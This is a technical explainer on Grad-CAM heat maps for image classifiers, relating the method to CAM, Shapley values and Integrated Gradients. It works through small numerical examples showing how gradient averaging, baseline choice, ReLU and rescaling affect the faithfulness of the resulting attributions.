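# Grad-CAM and its baseline: how the background signal and the differentiation target change the heat map

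## How Grad-CAM turns gradients and activations into a heat map

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) is a method for explaining the output of an image-recognition network. It takes a trained network, an image and one of the classes the network can assign, and produces a coarse heat map, laid over the image, whose bright areas mark the places that supported that class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The map for "tiger cat" covers the cat, and the map for "boxer" covers the dog.

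Grad-CAM works without retraining the network and uses two quantities from inside it. Activations measure how strongly the network responded at each place in the image, and gradients measure how sensitive the class score is to those responses. Both take little computation, but the best way to combine them is less obvious, and different combinations give different maps.

### Feature maps, logits and gradients

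A convolutional network processes an image in layers. A convolutional layer slides a small window of learned weights across its input and computes a weighted sum of the values under the window at every position. Because the weights stay the same everywhere, the results form a grid that shows where a certain pattern occurs, such as an edge in an early layer or perhaps part of an animal's head in a late one. A layer has many such windows, each with its own weights and its own output grid, called a channel. Each position in the grid is a location. The whole stack of grids is the feature map A, and A(c,h,w) is the activation of channel c at row h and column w. (Many papers instead call each channel a feature map.) A ReLU usually follows, replacing negative values with zero before the activations leave the layer.

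The grids are smaller in deeper layers. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier from 2014, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 locations, so each location corresponds to a patch of the image rather than a pixel.

Everything after the chosen layer is the head, f. It turns the feature map A into one score per class, called a logit, and softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Grad-CAM differentiates the logit, not the probability, and this choice affects the heat map. Once the user picks a class, f(A) is a single number, the logit for that class.

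The gradient of f has one entry for every activation, written ∂f/∂A(c,h,w). Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes when that activation changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. If the entry is 2, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all the entries in one pass from the output back to the layer. The gradient describes the head only near the current activations, so it may not show how the logit would change if an activation fell to zero.

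### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, built for networks with a very simple head. That head begins with global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its mean over all locations. It then takes a weighted sum of the means. Let N be the number of locations and u(c) the learned weight that connects channel c to the class. With Σ_c for a sum over channels and Σ_(h,w) for a sum over locations, the logit is

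f(A) = Σ_c u(c) · (1/N) · Σ_(h,w) A(c,h,w)

A full linear layer would also add a constant, the bias, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero and found that this made little difference to classification. The order of the two sums does not affect the result, so the same logit is also

f(A) = (1/N) · Σ_(h,w) M(h,w), where M(h,w) = Σ_c u(c) · A(c,h,w)

M is the class activation map, with one value per location, and the logit is exactly the mean of those values. For this kind of head, the map therefore divides the logit into contributions from each location without approximation. Enlarging M to the size of the image gives the heat map. On one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

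The method required changing the network. Many classifiers of the time ended in several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, so no single weight u(c) linked a channel to a class. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 channels followed by pooling and a linear layer, and fine-tuned the result on 1.3 million images. Classification accuracy usually fell by one or two percentage points; for VGG, the share of images with a wrong top guess rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. The map also explained the rebuilt network, which is a problem for anyone who wanted to understand the original.

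### The Grad-CAM algorithm

Selvaraju and colleagues kept CAM's weighted sum of channels but replaced u(c) with weights computed from the gradient, which is available for any differentiable head.

1. Run the image forward through the network. Store the feature map A at the chosen layer and the logit f(A) of the class to be explained.
2. Backpropagate from that logit alone to the chosen layer, with a starting signal of 1 for the class in question and 0 for every other class. This yields ∂f/∂A(c,h,w) for every channel and location.
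3. Average each channel's gradient over all N locations. The result is the pooled gradient, which serves as the channel's weight: α(c) = (1/N) · Σ_(h,w) ∂f/∂A(c,h,w).
4. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the channels up, location by location: Σ_c α(c) · A(c,h,w).
5. Apply a ReLU, so that negative totals become zero: L(h,w) = ReLU(Σ_c α(c) · A(c,h,w)).
6. Enlarge the grid L to the size of the image by interpolation and rescale its values for display.

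The averaging in step 3 reduces each channel's gradients to a single weight, α(c), and discards where in the channel they were large. The spatial pattern of the final map therefore comes entirely from the activations. Selvaraju and colleagues describe α(c) as a "partial linearization" of the network downstream of A. In effect, Grad-CAM treats the head, however complicated, as the pooled linear head that CAM requires, and uses α(c) as its weights.

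Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU in step 5 because they wanted the map to show only the places that support the class. They reasoned that places with a negative total probably belong to other objects in the picture. The ReLU acts on the total, so a channel with a negative weight still lowers the total at every location where it is active.

The user also has to choose the layer. Selvaraju and colleagues recommended the last convolutional layer because late layers respond to meaningful things such as object parts, while the fully connected layers after them lose the spatial arrangement. When they moved to shallower layers of VGG-16, the maps located the object progressively worse. The last convolutional layer is coarse, though, and they suspected that its 14 × 14 grid was why a segmentation system built on Grad-CAM missed the thin frames of some bicycles. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence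 (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists careful layer choice among the practical demands of using Grad-CAM to find clinically relevant regions.

The six steps work for any differentiable output f, not only a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied them to the words of an image caption and to answers about a picture. The computation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Methods that cover up patches of the image need a forward pass for each patch, and Selvaraju and colleagues say Grad-CAM is typically an order of magnitude more efficient.

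### Why Grad-CAM reduces to CAM on a pooled linear head

If Grad-CAM is a generalisation of CAM, the two should agree on the networks where CAM applies. They do, up to a constant and the ReLU, and the proof is short. For the pooled linear head

f(A) = Σ_c u(c) · (1/N) · Σ_(h,w) A(c,h,w)

each activation A(c,h,w) appears exactly once, multiplied by u(c)/N. Its gradient is therefore

∂f/∂A(c,h,w) = u(c)/N

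at every location. The mean of N equal numbers is that same number, so α(c) = u(c)/N. Substituting this in step 4 gives

Σ_c α(c) · A(c,h,w) = (1/N) · Σ_c u(c) · A(c,h,w) = M(h,w)/N

The Grad-CAM map is thus the class activation map divided by N, with its negative values set to zero. N is the same at every location, so rescaling the map for display removes it.

For example, suppose a layer has one channel and two locations, with activations 0.5 and 3, and the linear weight is u = 2. The mean activation is 1.75 and the logit is 3.5. The gradient is 2/2 = 1 at both locations, so the pooled gradient is 1 and the Grad-CAM map is (0.5, 3). The class activation map is (1, 6), which is larger by the constant factor N = 2.

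Selvaraju and colleagues give the relation in two forms. Their main text has α(c) equal to the linear weight, while their appendix has the two equal up to a factor of 1/N. The difference is one of convention. Zhou and colleagues define the pooled value as a plain sum over locations, without dividing by N, so the gradient is u(c) itself and the constant disappears.

The proof also applies beyond the rebuilt networks of 2015, because many later architectures, including the widely used ResNet family, end in the same kind of pooled linear head. At the last convolutional layer of those networks, Grad-CAM is CAM with a ReLU. The proof does not cover other heads or earlier layers. The gradient there generally differs from one location to the next, so the averaging in step 3 is a design choice rather than a consequence of the head's structure.

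### A worked example with two locations

The effect of that choice shows up in an example small enough to compute by hand. Keep one channel, two locations and the activations A = (0.5, 3), and replace the head with

f(A) = min(A1, 1)

where A1 and A2 are the activations at location 1 and location 2. The logit equals A1 until A1 reaches 1, and stays at 1 from there on. A2 does not appear at all. At the given activations the logit is 0.5.

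A small increase in A1 raises the logit by the same amount, so the gradient at location 1 is 1. Changing A2 does not affect the logit, so the gradient at location 2 is 0. The pooled gradient is the mean of the two, 0.5. Multiplying both activations by 0.5 gives the map.

| | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.5 | 3 |
| Gradient of the logit | 1 | 0 |
| Pooled gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
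| Grad-CAM map | 0.25 | 1.5 |

Both values are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. Location 2 is six times as bright as location 1, even though no change at location 2 could affect the logit.

After rescaling, this heat map is identical to the one from the pooled linear head above, where both locations did matter. With a single channel and a positive weight, Grad-CAM can only scale the activations, whatever the head does with them. Real layers have hundreds of channels with different weights, some of them negative, so the head does influence the pattern. Only experiments can show how often a real network produces a result as stark as this example.

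### The original localisation test

Selvaraju and colleagues could not work out the correct maps by hand, so they tested whether their maps showed where the object was. They used data from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a standard benchmark with 1,000 object categories and 50,000 validation images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). In the localisation task, a system must name the object and draw a box around it, and an answer counts as correct only if both the name and the box are good enough. VGG-16 had learned from class labels alone, so any box had to come from the heat map.

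Selvaraju and colleagues took an off-the-shelf VGG-16, computed a Grad-CAM map for each class it predicted, and kept the points whose value exceeded 15% of the map's maximum. They then drew a box around the largest connected region. The table gives the error rates they reported. Top-1 error is based on the network's best guess alone, and top-5 error on whether any of its five best guesses is correct.

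| Method | Network | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16, unchanged | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM | VGG-16, rebuilt and retrained | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Gradient at the pixels | VGG-16, unchanged | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| c-MWP, a rival backpropagation method | VGG-16, unchanged | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% |

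Grad-CAM had the lowest top-1 error and CAM the lowest top-5 error, but the top-1 lead overstates Grad-CAM's advantage. CAM's figure matches the one that Zhou and colleagues had published for their own rebuilt network, which misclassified more images and for which they used a threshold of 20%. Since a wrong label makes the whole answer wrong, the effect of classification errors can be removed by counting only images with a correct top guess. Among these, Grad-CAM's box was acceptable in about 62% of cases and CAM's in about 64%. CAM had also reached a top-1 error of 56.40% on a rebuilt version of another network, GoogLeNet. Grad-CAM therefore located objects about as well as CAM, not better, but it did so on a network that nobody had to rebuild, which was the more useful result in 2016.

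Selvaraju and colleagues ran ablations that changed one ingredient of Grad-CAM at a time, and the results suggest that quite different weighting rules can do about equally well on the localisation test. With one crop of each image instead of ten, standard Grad-CAM had a top-1 localisation error of 59.65%. Taking the maximum of each channel's gradient instead of the mean gave 59.96%. Taking absolute values of the gradients lowered the error to 58.19%, though Selvaraju and colleagues thought the maps looked a bit worse. They pointed out that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test hardly penalises a map that fails to tell classes apart.

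Removing the ReLU had a far larger effect, raising the error to 74.98%. This is puzzling because a threshold at 15% of a positive maximum already excludes every negative value. The most likely explanation is that the maps without a ReLU were rescaled to make their lowest value zero before the threshold was applied. If so, part of the 15-point gap comes from the rescaling rather than from any benefit of the ReLU.

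Whatever the threshold, a box around the object shows agreement with a human annotator, and the network may have relied on something else. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on this family of methods, that a map can overlap the object and still misrepresent a model that relied on the background.

### Present use and the missing comparison

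Ten years on, Eshghi and colleagues rank Grad-CAM-style methods as "the fastest and most convenient first-line diagnostic tools", but note that the maps are coarse and that the averaged gradient can weaken when the model is saturated, meaning its score no longer responds to further evidence. The method is now common in medical imaging. In the systematic review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of the 76 recorded uses of an explanation method. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, it appears in 31 of 127 studies, typically to illustrate where the model focused. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, found that Grad-CAM and its variants were the most frequent family of methods in 32 studies of volumetric scans, and that few studies measured the quality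 of the maps.

Researchers have also applied Grad-CAM to vision transformers, which represent an image as a sequence of patch vectors instead of convolutional grids. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, identified 175 papers that do this, most of which don't fully explain how. It is not obvious what should count as A in a transformer. It could be the patch vectors, the attention weights that govern how patches exchange information, or one of several other internal quantities, and each choice gives the map a different meaning.

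Most users presumably read a bright area as a part of the image that the prediction depended on, meaning that the score would change if the part were absent. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 photographs and ranked the patches by how much the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and Grad-CAM's heat maps was 0.254, which was higher than CAM's 0.208 but still low.

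Masking a patch of an image requires choosing what to replace it with, such as black, grey or a blur, and the score may depend on that choice. Grad-CAM's formula doesn't explicitly include such a choice. It multiplies a rate of change by the activation A, but a rate of change gives an amount only when multiplied by the difference between two states, and A is just one of them. The other could be zero, the layer's average activation over ordinary images, or its response to an empty scene, and these may give different maps.

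## Grad-CAM as a derivative through a masked feature map

Grad-CAM's formula has no second state to compare the activations with, but we can add one. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021) treats a heat map as a division of credit among the locations of the feature map, where each location either keeps its signal or has it replaced by a background signal. The paper studies image search, in which a network scores how similar two images are, but the same construction works for any head that outputs a single number.

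This construction makes Grad-CAM a rough estimate of a known rule for dividing credit, with zero as the background. The derivation uses little more than the chain rule, but one step is easy to get wrong.

### The masking game

In game theory, a cooperative game consists of some players and a value function v, which gives the payoff that each group of players would earn together. The players might be the employees of a company and the payoff its profit. The problem is to divide the whole company's profit fairly among them.

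Hamilton and colleagues allow several kinds of player, including patches of the image. The players that lead to Grad-CAM are the locations (h,w) of the feature map. All channels at a location are kept or masked together, so the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, with 14 × 14 locations and 512 channels, has 196 players rather than about 100,000.

The mask T records which locations take part. T(h,w) = 1 means that the location keeps its activations, and T(h,w) = 0 means that the background b stands in for them. Values in between blend the two. The head therefore receives the masked input X, with entries

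X(c,h,w) = b(c,h,w) + T(h,w) · (A(c,h,w) − b(c,h,w))

and the value of the game is the score that results:

v(T) = f(b + T(A − b))

If every location keeps its signal, v is f(A), the logit for the actual image. If none does, v is f(b).

T always marks the signal that stays. Hamilton and colleagues switch between conventions. When they introduce the game theory, the set S contains the features that stay. When they define the masking function, S contains the parts that the background replaces. In their proof about Grad-CAM, a mask of ones again means the full signal. Under the opposite convention to ours, adding a player would remove signal, and every credit would change sign.

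The head from the worked example, f(A) = min(A1, 1), can be applied to activations A = (0.5, 3) with a background of zero. The four on-or-off masks give v(0,0) = 0, v(1,0) = 0.5, v(0,1) = 0 and v(1,1) = 0.5, so the value depends only on whether location 1 is on.

Besides substituting fixed values, one can model absence with a conditional approach, which averages the model's output over all inputs that share the features still present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind such methods, lists both approaches. The conditional approach stays closer to realistic inputs, but it can credit a feature that the model never uses. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example with the function y² and a second variable x, where x = 5 occurs only with y = 5. At that point, x receives half of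 the 22.5 units of credit even though it does not appear in the function. This cannot happen with a fixed background, because v changes only when f does.

The game covers only the head, because the layers before A have already run when it starts. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, contrasts this with SHAP, which explains the whole network because its players are features of the raw input. Each activation in A also depends on a sizeable region of the image, so a fair credit for location (h,w) is not quite a fair credit for the pixels underneath it.

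### Four axioms for dividing the credit

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley showed that only one way of dividing the payoff of a cooperative game meets a few modest requirements. For the masking game, the requirements are as follows.

- Dummy: a location that never changes the score, whichever other locations are present, receives no credit.
- Symmetry: two locations receive equal credit if adding either one to any group of the others gives the same score.
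- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its credits are the same weighted sum of their credits.
- Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency: the credits add up to f(A) − f(b).

The Shapley value is the rule that satisfies all four. If the locations join one at a time, a location's Shapley value is the average rise in v when it joins, taken over all possible orders.

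In the example with two locations, location 1 raises v by 0.5 whether it is added first or second, and location 2 never changes v. The Shapley values are therefore (0.5, 0), which add up to f(A) − f(0) = 0.5. The Grad-CAM map was (0.25, 1.5), which adds up to 1.75 and assigns most of that total to location 2, which has no effect.

The axioms constrain how to divide the credit once v is given. They do not guarantee that the map is useful or that the background was a sensible choice. Completeness also puts the credits in the same unit as the logit, so a reader can check them against the score. A credit of 0.5 means half a unit of logit.

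For the pooled linear head, the Shapley value is easy to calculate. Substituting the masked input into that head gives

v(T) = f(b) + Σ_(h,w) T(h,w) · (1/N) · Σ_c u(c) · (A(c,h,w) − b(c,h,w))

Each location adds a fixed amount to this sum, regardless of which others are present, so that amount is its Shapley value. With b = 0 it equals M(h,w)/N, the class activation map divided by the number of locations. CAM therefore gives a fair division in Shapley's sense, up to a constant factor, on the networks Zhou and colleagues designed it for. Hamilton and colleagues prove the corresponding result for image search. They use the linearity axiom to split the score into one term per location, the dummy axiom to discard the terms of other locations, and the completeness axiom to fix the size of the remaining term.

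For other heads, calculating exact Shapley values for 196 locations would require the score for 2^196 masks, or about 10^59. *Shap-CAM* (2022) uses Shapley values for this kind of game, replacing each absent location with the feature map's average value. In practice this requires sampling, so a heat map takes many evaluations of the head instead of one backward pass.

### Integrated Gradients and the Aumann-Shapley value

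A cheaper approach brings all the locations in together, gradually, and uses gradients to measure what each contributes on the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced this idea to machine learning as Integrated Gradients. For a function F, an input x and a baseline x′, the credit of variable i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

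The number α marks a position on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front of it is the difference between the input and the baseline.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As α increases, F changes at a rate equal to the sum over i of (x_i − x′_i) times the gradient for variable i. Integrating this rate over the whole line gives F(x) − F(x′). A single gradient at the input does not guarantee completeness. Dummy also holds because a variable with no effect has a zero gradient everywhere, and linearity holds because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients.

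Economists had already derived the same formula for sharing the cost of a project among participants whose demands can be of any size. They call it the Aumann-Shapley value, after a 1974 book. Sundararajan and Najmi explain how it extends the ordinary Shapley value. They divide the change in each variable into m equal steps, treat each step as a separate player, and let the players join in random order. With m = 1, this is the Shapley value. As m grows, the variables advance at nearly the same pace in almost every order, so the route approaches the straight line. For smooth functions, the result approaches Integrated Gradients. In the masking game, one step raises T(h,w) by 1/m, so the game needs masks with values between 0 and 1.

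Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with the function min(x1, x2), baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Changing only one variable from its baseline value leaves the minimum at 0, so whichever is changed second gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each variable a Shapley value of 1/2. Along the straight line from baseline to input, x1 is the smaller variable and determines the minimum, so Integrated Gradients gives x1 a credit of 1 and x2 a credit of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective, and it is hard to see what would settle it.

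The claim to uniqueness is also weaker for gradual masks. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, infinitely many rules satisfy the four axioms when variables are continuous. They obtain uniqueness for Integrated Gradients by adding two requirements. First, changing a variable's units or zero point must not change its credit. Second, if F depends only on the sum of the variables and the baseline is zero, the credits must be proportional to the variables' values.

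Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier relied on a theorem about path methods, which integrate gradients along a path, not necessarily straight, from the baseline to the input. They stated that only path methods satisfy four axioms: dummy, linearity, completeness, and the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same credits. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that averages of several path methods also satisfy these axioms, and that the theorem applies only to monotone paths, along which no variable reverses direction. Integrated Gradients therefore satisfies the four axioms, but so do other methods.

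### The derivative with respect to the mask

To apply Integrated Gradients to the masking game, treat v as the function and the mask as its input. The baseline is a mask of zeros and the input is a mask of ones, so their difference is 1 at every location. The point at position α on the line between them is a mask whose entries all equal α. The credit of a location is then

credit(h,w) = ∫₀¹ ∂v/∂T(h,w) dα, evaluated where every entry of T equals α

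The chain rule gives the derivative inside the integral. Changing T(h,w) affects the masked input X only at location (h,w), where it affects every channel. From the definition of X, the rate at which X(c,h,w) changes with T(h,w) is A(c,h,w) − b(c,h,w). Multiplying this by the gradient of the head and summing over the channels gives

∂v/∂T(h,w) = Σ_c (A(c,h,w) − b(c,h,w)) · ∂f/∂X(c,h,w)

The gradient of f is evaluated at the blended feature map X, not at the original A. Halfway between A and b, for example, the head receives (A + b)/2, so the backward pass has to be run at that point.

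Putting the derivative back into the integral yields

credit(h,w) = ∫₀¹ Σ_c (A(c,h,w) − b(c,h,w)) · ∂f/∂X(c,h,w) dα, with X = b + α(A − b)

Hamilton and colleagues call this map IGCAM. Applying Integrated Gradients to every activation separately and then summing the credits over channels at each location gives the same map. The mask is therefore not strictly needed for the calculation, but it makes clear that the players are locations. The credits add up to v(ones) − v(zeros), which is f(A) − f(b).

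### From one sample to Grad-CAM

A computer estimates the integral by averaging the integrand over a number of sample points. The formula that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend places m samples at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. With m = 1, the only sample is at α = 1, where the head receives the unmodified feature map A. If the background is zero as well, the estimate becomes

credit(h,w) ≈ Σ_c A(c,h,w) · ∂f/∂A(c,h,w)

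This is the activation-times-gradient map. With a ReLU applied to its totals, it also goes by the name HiResCAM.

Now suppose that, within each channel, the gradient is the same at every location. Each gradient then equals its own mean, which is the pooled gradient α(c). (The pooled gradient always carries a channel in brackets and is unrelated to the path position α.) The estimate becomes

credit(h,w) ≈ Σ_c α(c) · A(c,h,w)

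which is the Grad-CAM map before its ReLU. This is the content of Proposition 4.2 of Hamilton and colleagues. It states that Grad-CAM is equivalent to Integrated Gradients on the mask, with a zero background and one sample at α = 1, only if the head has "spatially invariant derivatives", meaning equal gradients at all locations of a channel. In the typical case the gradients differ, and Grad-CAM can then violate the dummy axiom.

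The proof of the proposition shows that equal gradients are sufficient for Grad-CAM and the activation-times-gradient map to agree. They are not necessary on a single feature map, because differences between channels can cancel. For example, suppose there are two channels and two locations, all four activations are 1, and the head computes twice the activation of channel 1 at location 1 plus twice the activation of channel 2 at location 2. The gradients are (2, 0) for channel 1 and (0, 2) for channel 2, so both pooled gradients are 1, and both maps are (2, 2). The maps no longer agree if the two channels' activations differ at either location, so this kind of agreement is of little use in practice.

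The single sample can also be inaccurate when the gradients are equal. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the cube of a sum, which can serve here as a head with one channel and two locations, f(A) = (A1 + A2)³, with A = (5, 1) and b = 0. The score is 216, and Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36. The gradient at A is 3 · 6² = 108 at both locations, so Grad-CAM and the activation-times-gradient map both give (540, 108). The ratio of 5 to 1 is correct, but the total is 648, three times the score. With one channel, this affects only the scale, which the display removes. With several channels, one channel's gradient might shrink along the path while another's grows. A single sample could then give the channels the wrong relative weights and change the pattern of the map.

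Using a single sample thus loses completeness but keeps the dummy property, because a location whose mask value never affects the score also has a derivative of zero at α = 1. It also keeps linearity, and it gives two locations the same attribution whenever swapping their mask values leaves v unchanged. Grad-CAM loses other properties because it averages the gradients, not because it uses a single sample.

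Cai also derives the activation-times-gradient map from the ordinary Shapley value, by replacing f with its linear approximation at A. In the approximate game, a location adds its activations times their gradients whichever other locations are present, so this amount is its Shapley value. The two derivations agree because the Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values are identical for linear functions. All four axioms hold for the approximate game, but its credits add up to the fall in the score that the linear approximation predicts if all activations dropped to zero. This prediction may be far off. In the cubic example, it is a fall of 648 from a score of 216.

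*GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026), a preprint that combines several attribution methods, instead describes the linear term as an expansion around zero activations. Cai's description fits Grad-CAM better because Grad-CAM computes the gradient at the actual feature map, whereas an expansion around zero would use the gradient at α = 0.

### Which variable to differentiate

Hamilton and colleagues use two masks in their integral. The original mask M consists of ones, and the scaled mask αM appears in the blend b + αM(A − b). They warn twice that the derivative is taken with respect to the "full input" and "not just the mask", and add that readers can miss this difference if they read the original Integrated Gradients equations quickly.

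The correct variable is the scaled mask, T = αM. Differentiating with respect to M instead sends the chain rule through the product αM and brings in an extra factor:

With respect to T: Σ_c (A(c,h,w) − b(c,h,w)) · ∂f/∂X(c,h,w)

With respect to M: α · Σ_c (A(c,h,w) − b(c,h,w)) · ∂f/∂X(c,h,w)

The phrase "full input" could also suggest differentiating with respect to the blended feature map X itself, which would give a separate number for each channel and leave out the factor A − b. Hamilton and colleagues cannot mean this, because their proof contains the activation as a factor. Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the ambiguity in their general formula for path methods, which explicitly takes the derivative with respect to the current point on the path and has a separate factor for how fast that point moves.

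The earlier example shows the size of the error. The arithmetic is this report's own, since Hamilton and colleagues give no numbers for this step. With f(A) = min(A1, 1), A = (0.5, 3) and b = 0, the first activation along the path is 0.5α. It stays below the ceiling of 1, so the gradient is always 1 at location 1 and 0 at location 2. The correct credit for location 1 is the integral of 0.5 over α from 0 to 1, which is 0.5. The mistaken credit is the integral of 0.5α over the same range, which is 0.25.

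| Variable | Sample at α = 1, location 1 | Full integral, location 1 | Full integral, location 2 | Sum of credits | f(A) − f(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled mask T = αM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Original mask M | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The mistaken version accounts for only half of the score, so it breaks completeness. The two versions agree at α = 1, where the extra factor equals 1. Grad-CAM takes its only sample there, so a comparison with plain Grad-CAM cannot reveal the mistake. With two samples, at α = 0.5 and α = 1, the mistaken version gives 0.375 for location 1, and further samples bring the result closer to 0.25. Adding samples therefore moves the estimate steadily away from the correct value, though a user might expect it to improve the estimate.

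In general, integration by parts shows that the mistaken credits add up to f(A) minus the average score along the path, rather than f(A) minus f(b). For the head above, the average score is 0.25, so the mistaken credits add up to 0.25.

If the gradients stay constant along the path, the error halves every credit, and rescaling the map hides it. Otherwise, the error also changes the pattern. For example, suppose the head is min(A1, 1) + A2, with A = (4, 1) and b = 0. Each location contributes 1 to the score of 2, so the correct credits are (1, 1). Location 1 affects the score only in the first quarter of the path, before its activation reaches the ceiling of 1, and the factor α is small there. The mistaken credits are 4 · (0.25²/2) = 0.125 for location 1 and 0.5 for location 2, so two equally important locations differ in brightness by a factor of four.

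The mistake is easy to make in code. A programmer creates a mask of ones, multiplies it by α, runs the head on the blend and takes the gradient with respect to the original mask of ones. The software correctly returns the derivative with respect to M. One remedy is to create the scaled mask as a new variable for every sample and take the gradient with respect to that variable. Another is to take the gradient at the blended feature map, multiply it by A − b and sum over channels, without using a mask. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the credits add up approximately to the difference between the two scores. With enough samples, this check would normally expose the extra factor.

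### What the final ReLU and the rescaling do to the axioms

The derivation so far ends at the weighted sum of channels, before the final ReLU, enlargement and rescaling. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) rescales the map by min-max normalisation, which subtracts the map's lowest value and divides by the range, so the values run from 0 to 1.

The ReLU breaks linearity, as Fanale stresses. Suppose the total at one location is 2 for one score and −1 for another. Applying the ReLU to the total for the summed score gives 1, but applying it to each total separately and then adding gives 2. The ReLU also breaks completeness whenever it removes a negative total. If two locations have totals of 3 and −1 and the score is 2, the map after the ReLU adds up to 3. The ReLU preserves dummy and symmetry because it keeps zero at zero and equal values equal.

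If every total is already at or above zero, the ReLU changes nothing. Fanale notes that this is guaranteed when all activations and all pooled gradients are non-negative. Activations usually are, because they have passed through the network's own ReLU, but pooled gradients can be negative.

The effects of the different operations on a map that satisfied an axiom beforehand are:

| Axiom | ReLU on each total | Division by the maximum | Min-max normalisation without a ReLU |
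|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Holds | Holds | Fails if any total is negative |
| Symmetry | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Linearity | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Completeness | Fails if any total is negative | Fails unless the maximum is 1 | Fails in general |

Min-max normalisation is the most harmful of these when the map contains negative values, because it moves the zero point. Totals of −1, 0 and 3 become 0, 0.25 and 1. The middle location had no effect on the score but now appears faintly lit, while the location that lowered the score looks neutral. Applying a ReLU first prevents this, since the totals become 0, 0 and 3, which rescale to 0, 0 and 1. If all totals are positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and normalisation still sets the smallest total to zero.

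The position of the ReLU also matters. Some later Grad-CAM variants apply one inside the sum, to the gradients or to each channel's contribution. Cai argues that it belongs outside, because a credit describes a whole location and only a positive credit means the location raised the score. The dummy axiom supports him. Suppose a head subtracts channel 2 from channel 1 at a location where both activations are 2. With a zero background, the channels cancel under every mask, so the location never affects the score and the axiom requires its credit to be 0. A ReLU outside the sum gives 2 − 2 = 0, but a ReLU inside the sum removes the negative term first and gives 2.

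Even outside the sum, the ReLU discards information. Cai suggests that the map before the ReLU is the more faithful explanation, since some areas count against the class. Rescaling also loses the size of the credits. A map that accounts for 20 units of logit and one that accounts for 2 can look identical after each is divided by its maximum, so brightness is not comparable between images. Testing completeness, or subtracting one class's map from another's, requires the signed grid from before the ReLU.

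## What averaging the gradient over locations does

Grad-CAM and the activation-times-gradient map use the same activations and gradients. They differ only in that Grad-CAM replaces each channel's gradients with their mean before multiplying. This averaging can give credit to a location that has no effect on the score, which violates the dummy axiom.

### How an unused location gets credit

If the head does not use a location, the gradient ∂f/∂A(c,h,w) is zero there in every channel, and so is the activation-times-gradient map. Grad-CAM instead multiplies the activation at that location by the pooled gradient α(c), which is a mean over all locations and so is usually not zero. Any credit the location receives therefore comes only from gradients at other locations.

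In the earlier example with the head min(A1, 1) and activations (0.5, 3), multiplying each activation by its gradient gives the map (0.5, 0), which equals the Shapley values. Grad-CAM gives (0.25, 1.5) because averaging moves half of the gradient from location 1 to location 2, where it multiplies an activation six times as large.

Averaging the gradient also explains why the Grad-CAM map adds up to 1.75 when the score is only 0.5. For one channel, the Grad-CAM map adds up to N times the mean gradient times the mean activation, while the activation-times-gradient map adds up to N times the mean of their product. These totals differ whenever gradients and activations are correlated across locations. In the example, Grad-CAM's total is higher because the large activation coincides with the zero gradient. It would be lower if the large activation coincided with the large gradient.

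With several channels, some pooled gradients may be negative, so the total at an unused location can be negative too. The final ReLU then sets it to zero, and the location is correctly dark only because the error happened to be negative.

### A similarity score without the left half

Hamilton and colleagues give a larger counterexample in the supplement to their paper. Their score compares two images by averaging each channel over all locations and taking the cosine similarity of the two resulting vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. Before averaging the second image's feature map, they multiply it by a fixed grid that is 0 in the left half and 1 in the right half, so nothing in the left half can affect the score.

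For each channel c, the gradient is k(c) at every location in the right half and zero at every location in the left half. Its mean is k(c)/2, and Grad-CAM applies this weight to both halves. The right half of the map is therefore correct apart from a factor of 2, which rescaling removes. The left half looks as if the head used it the same way as the right.

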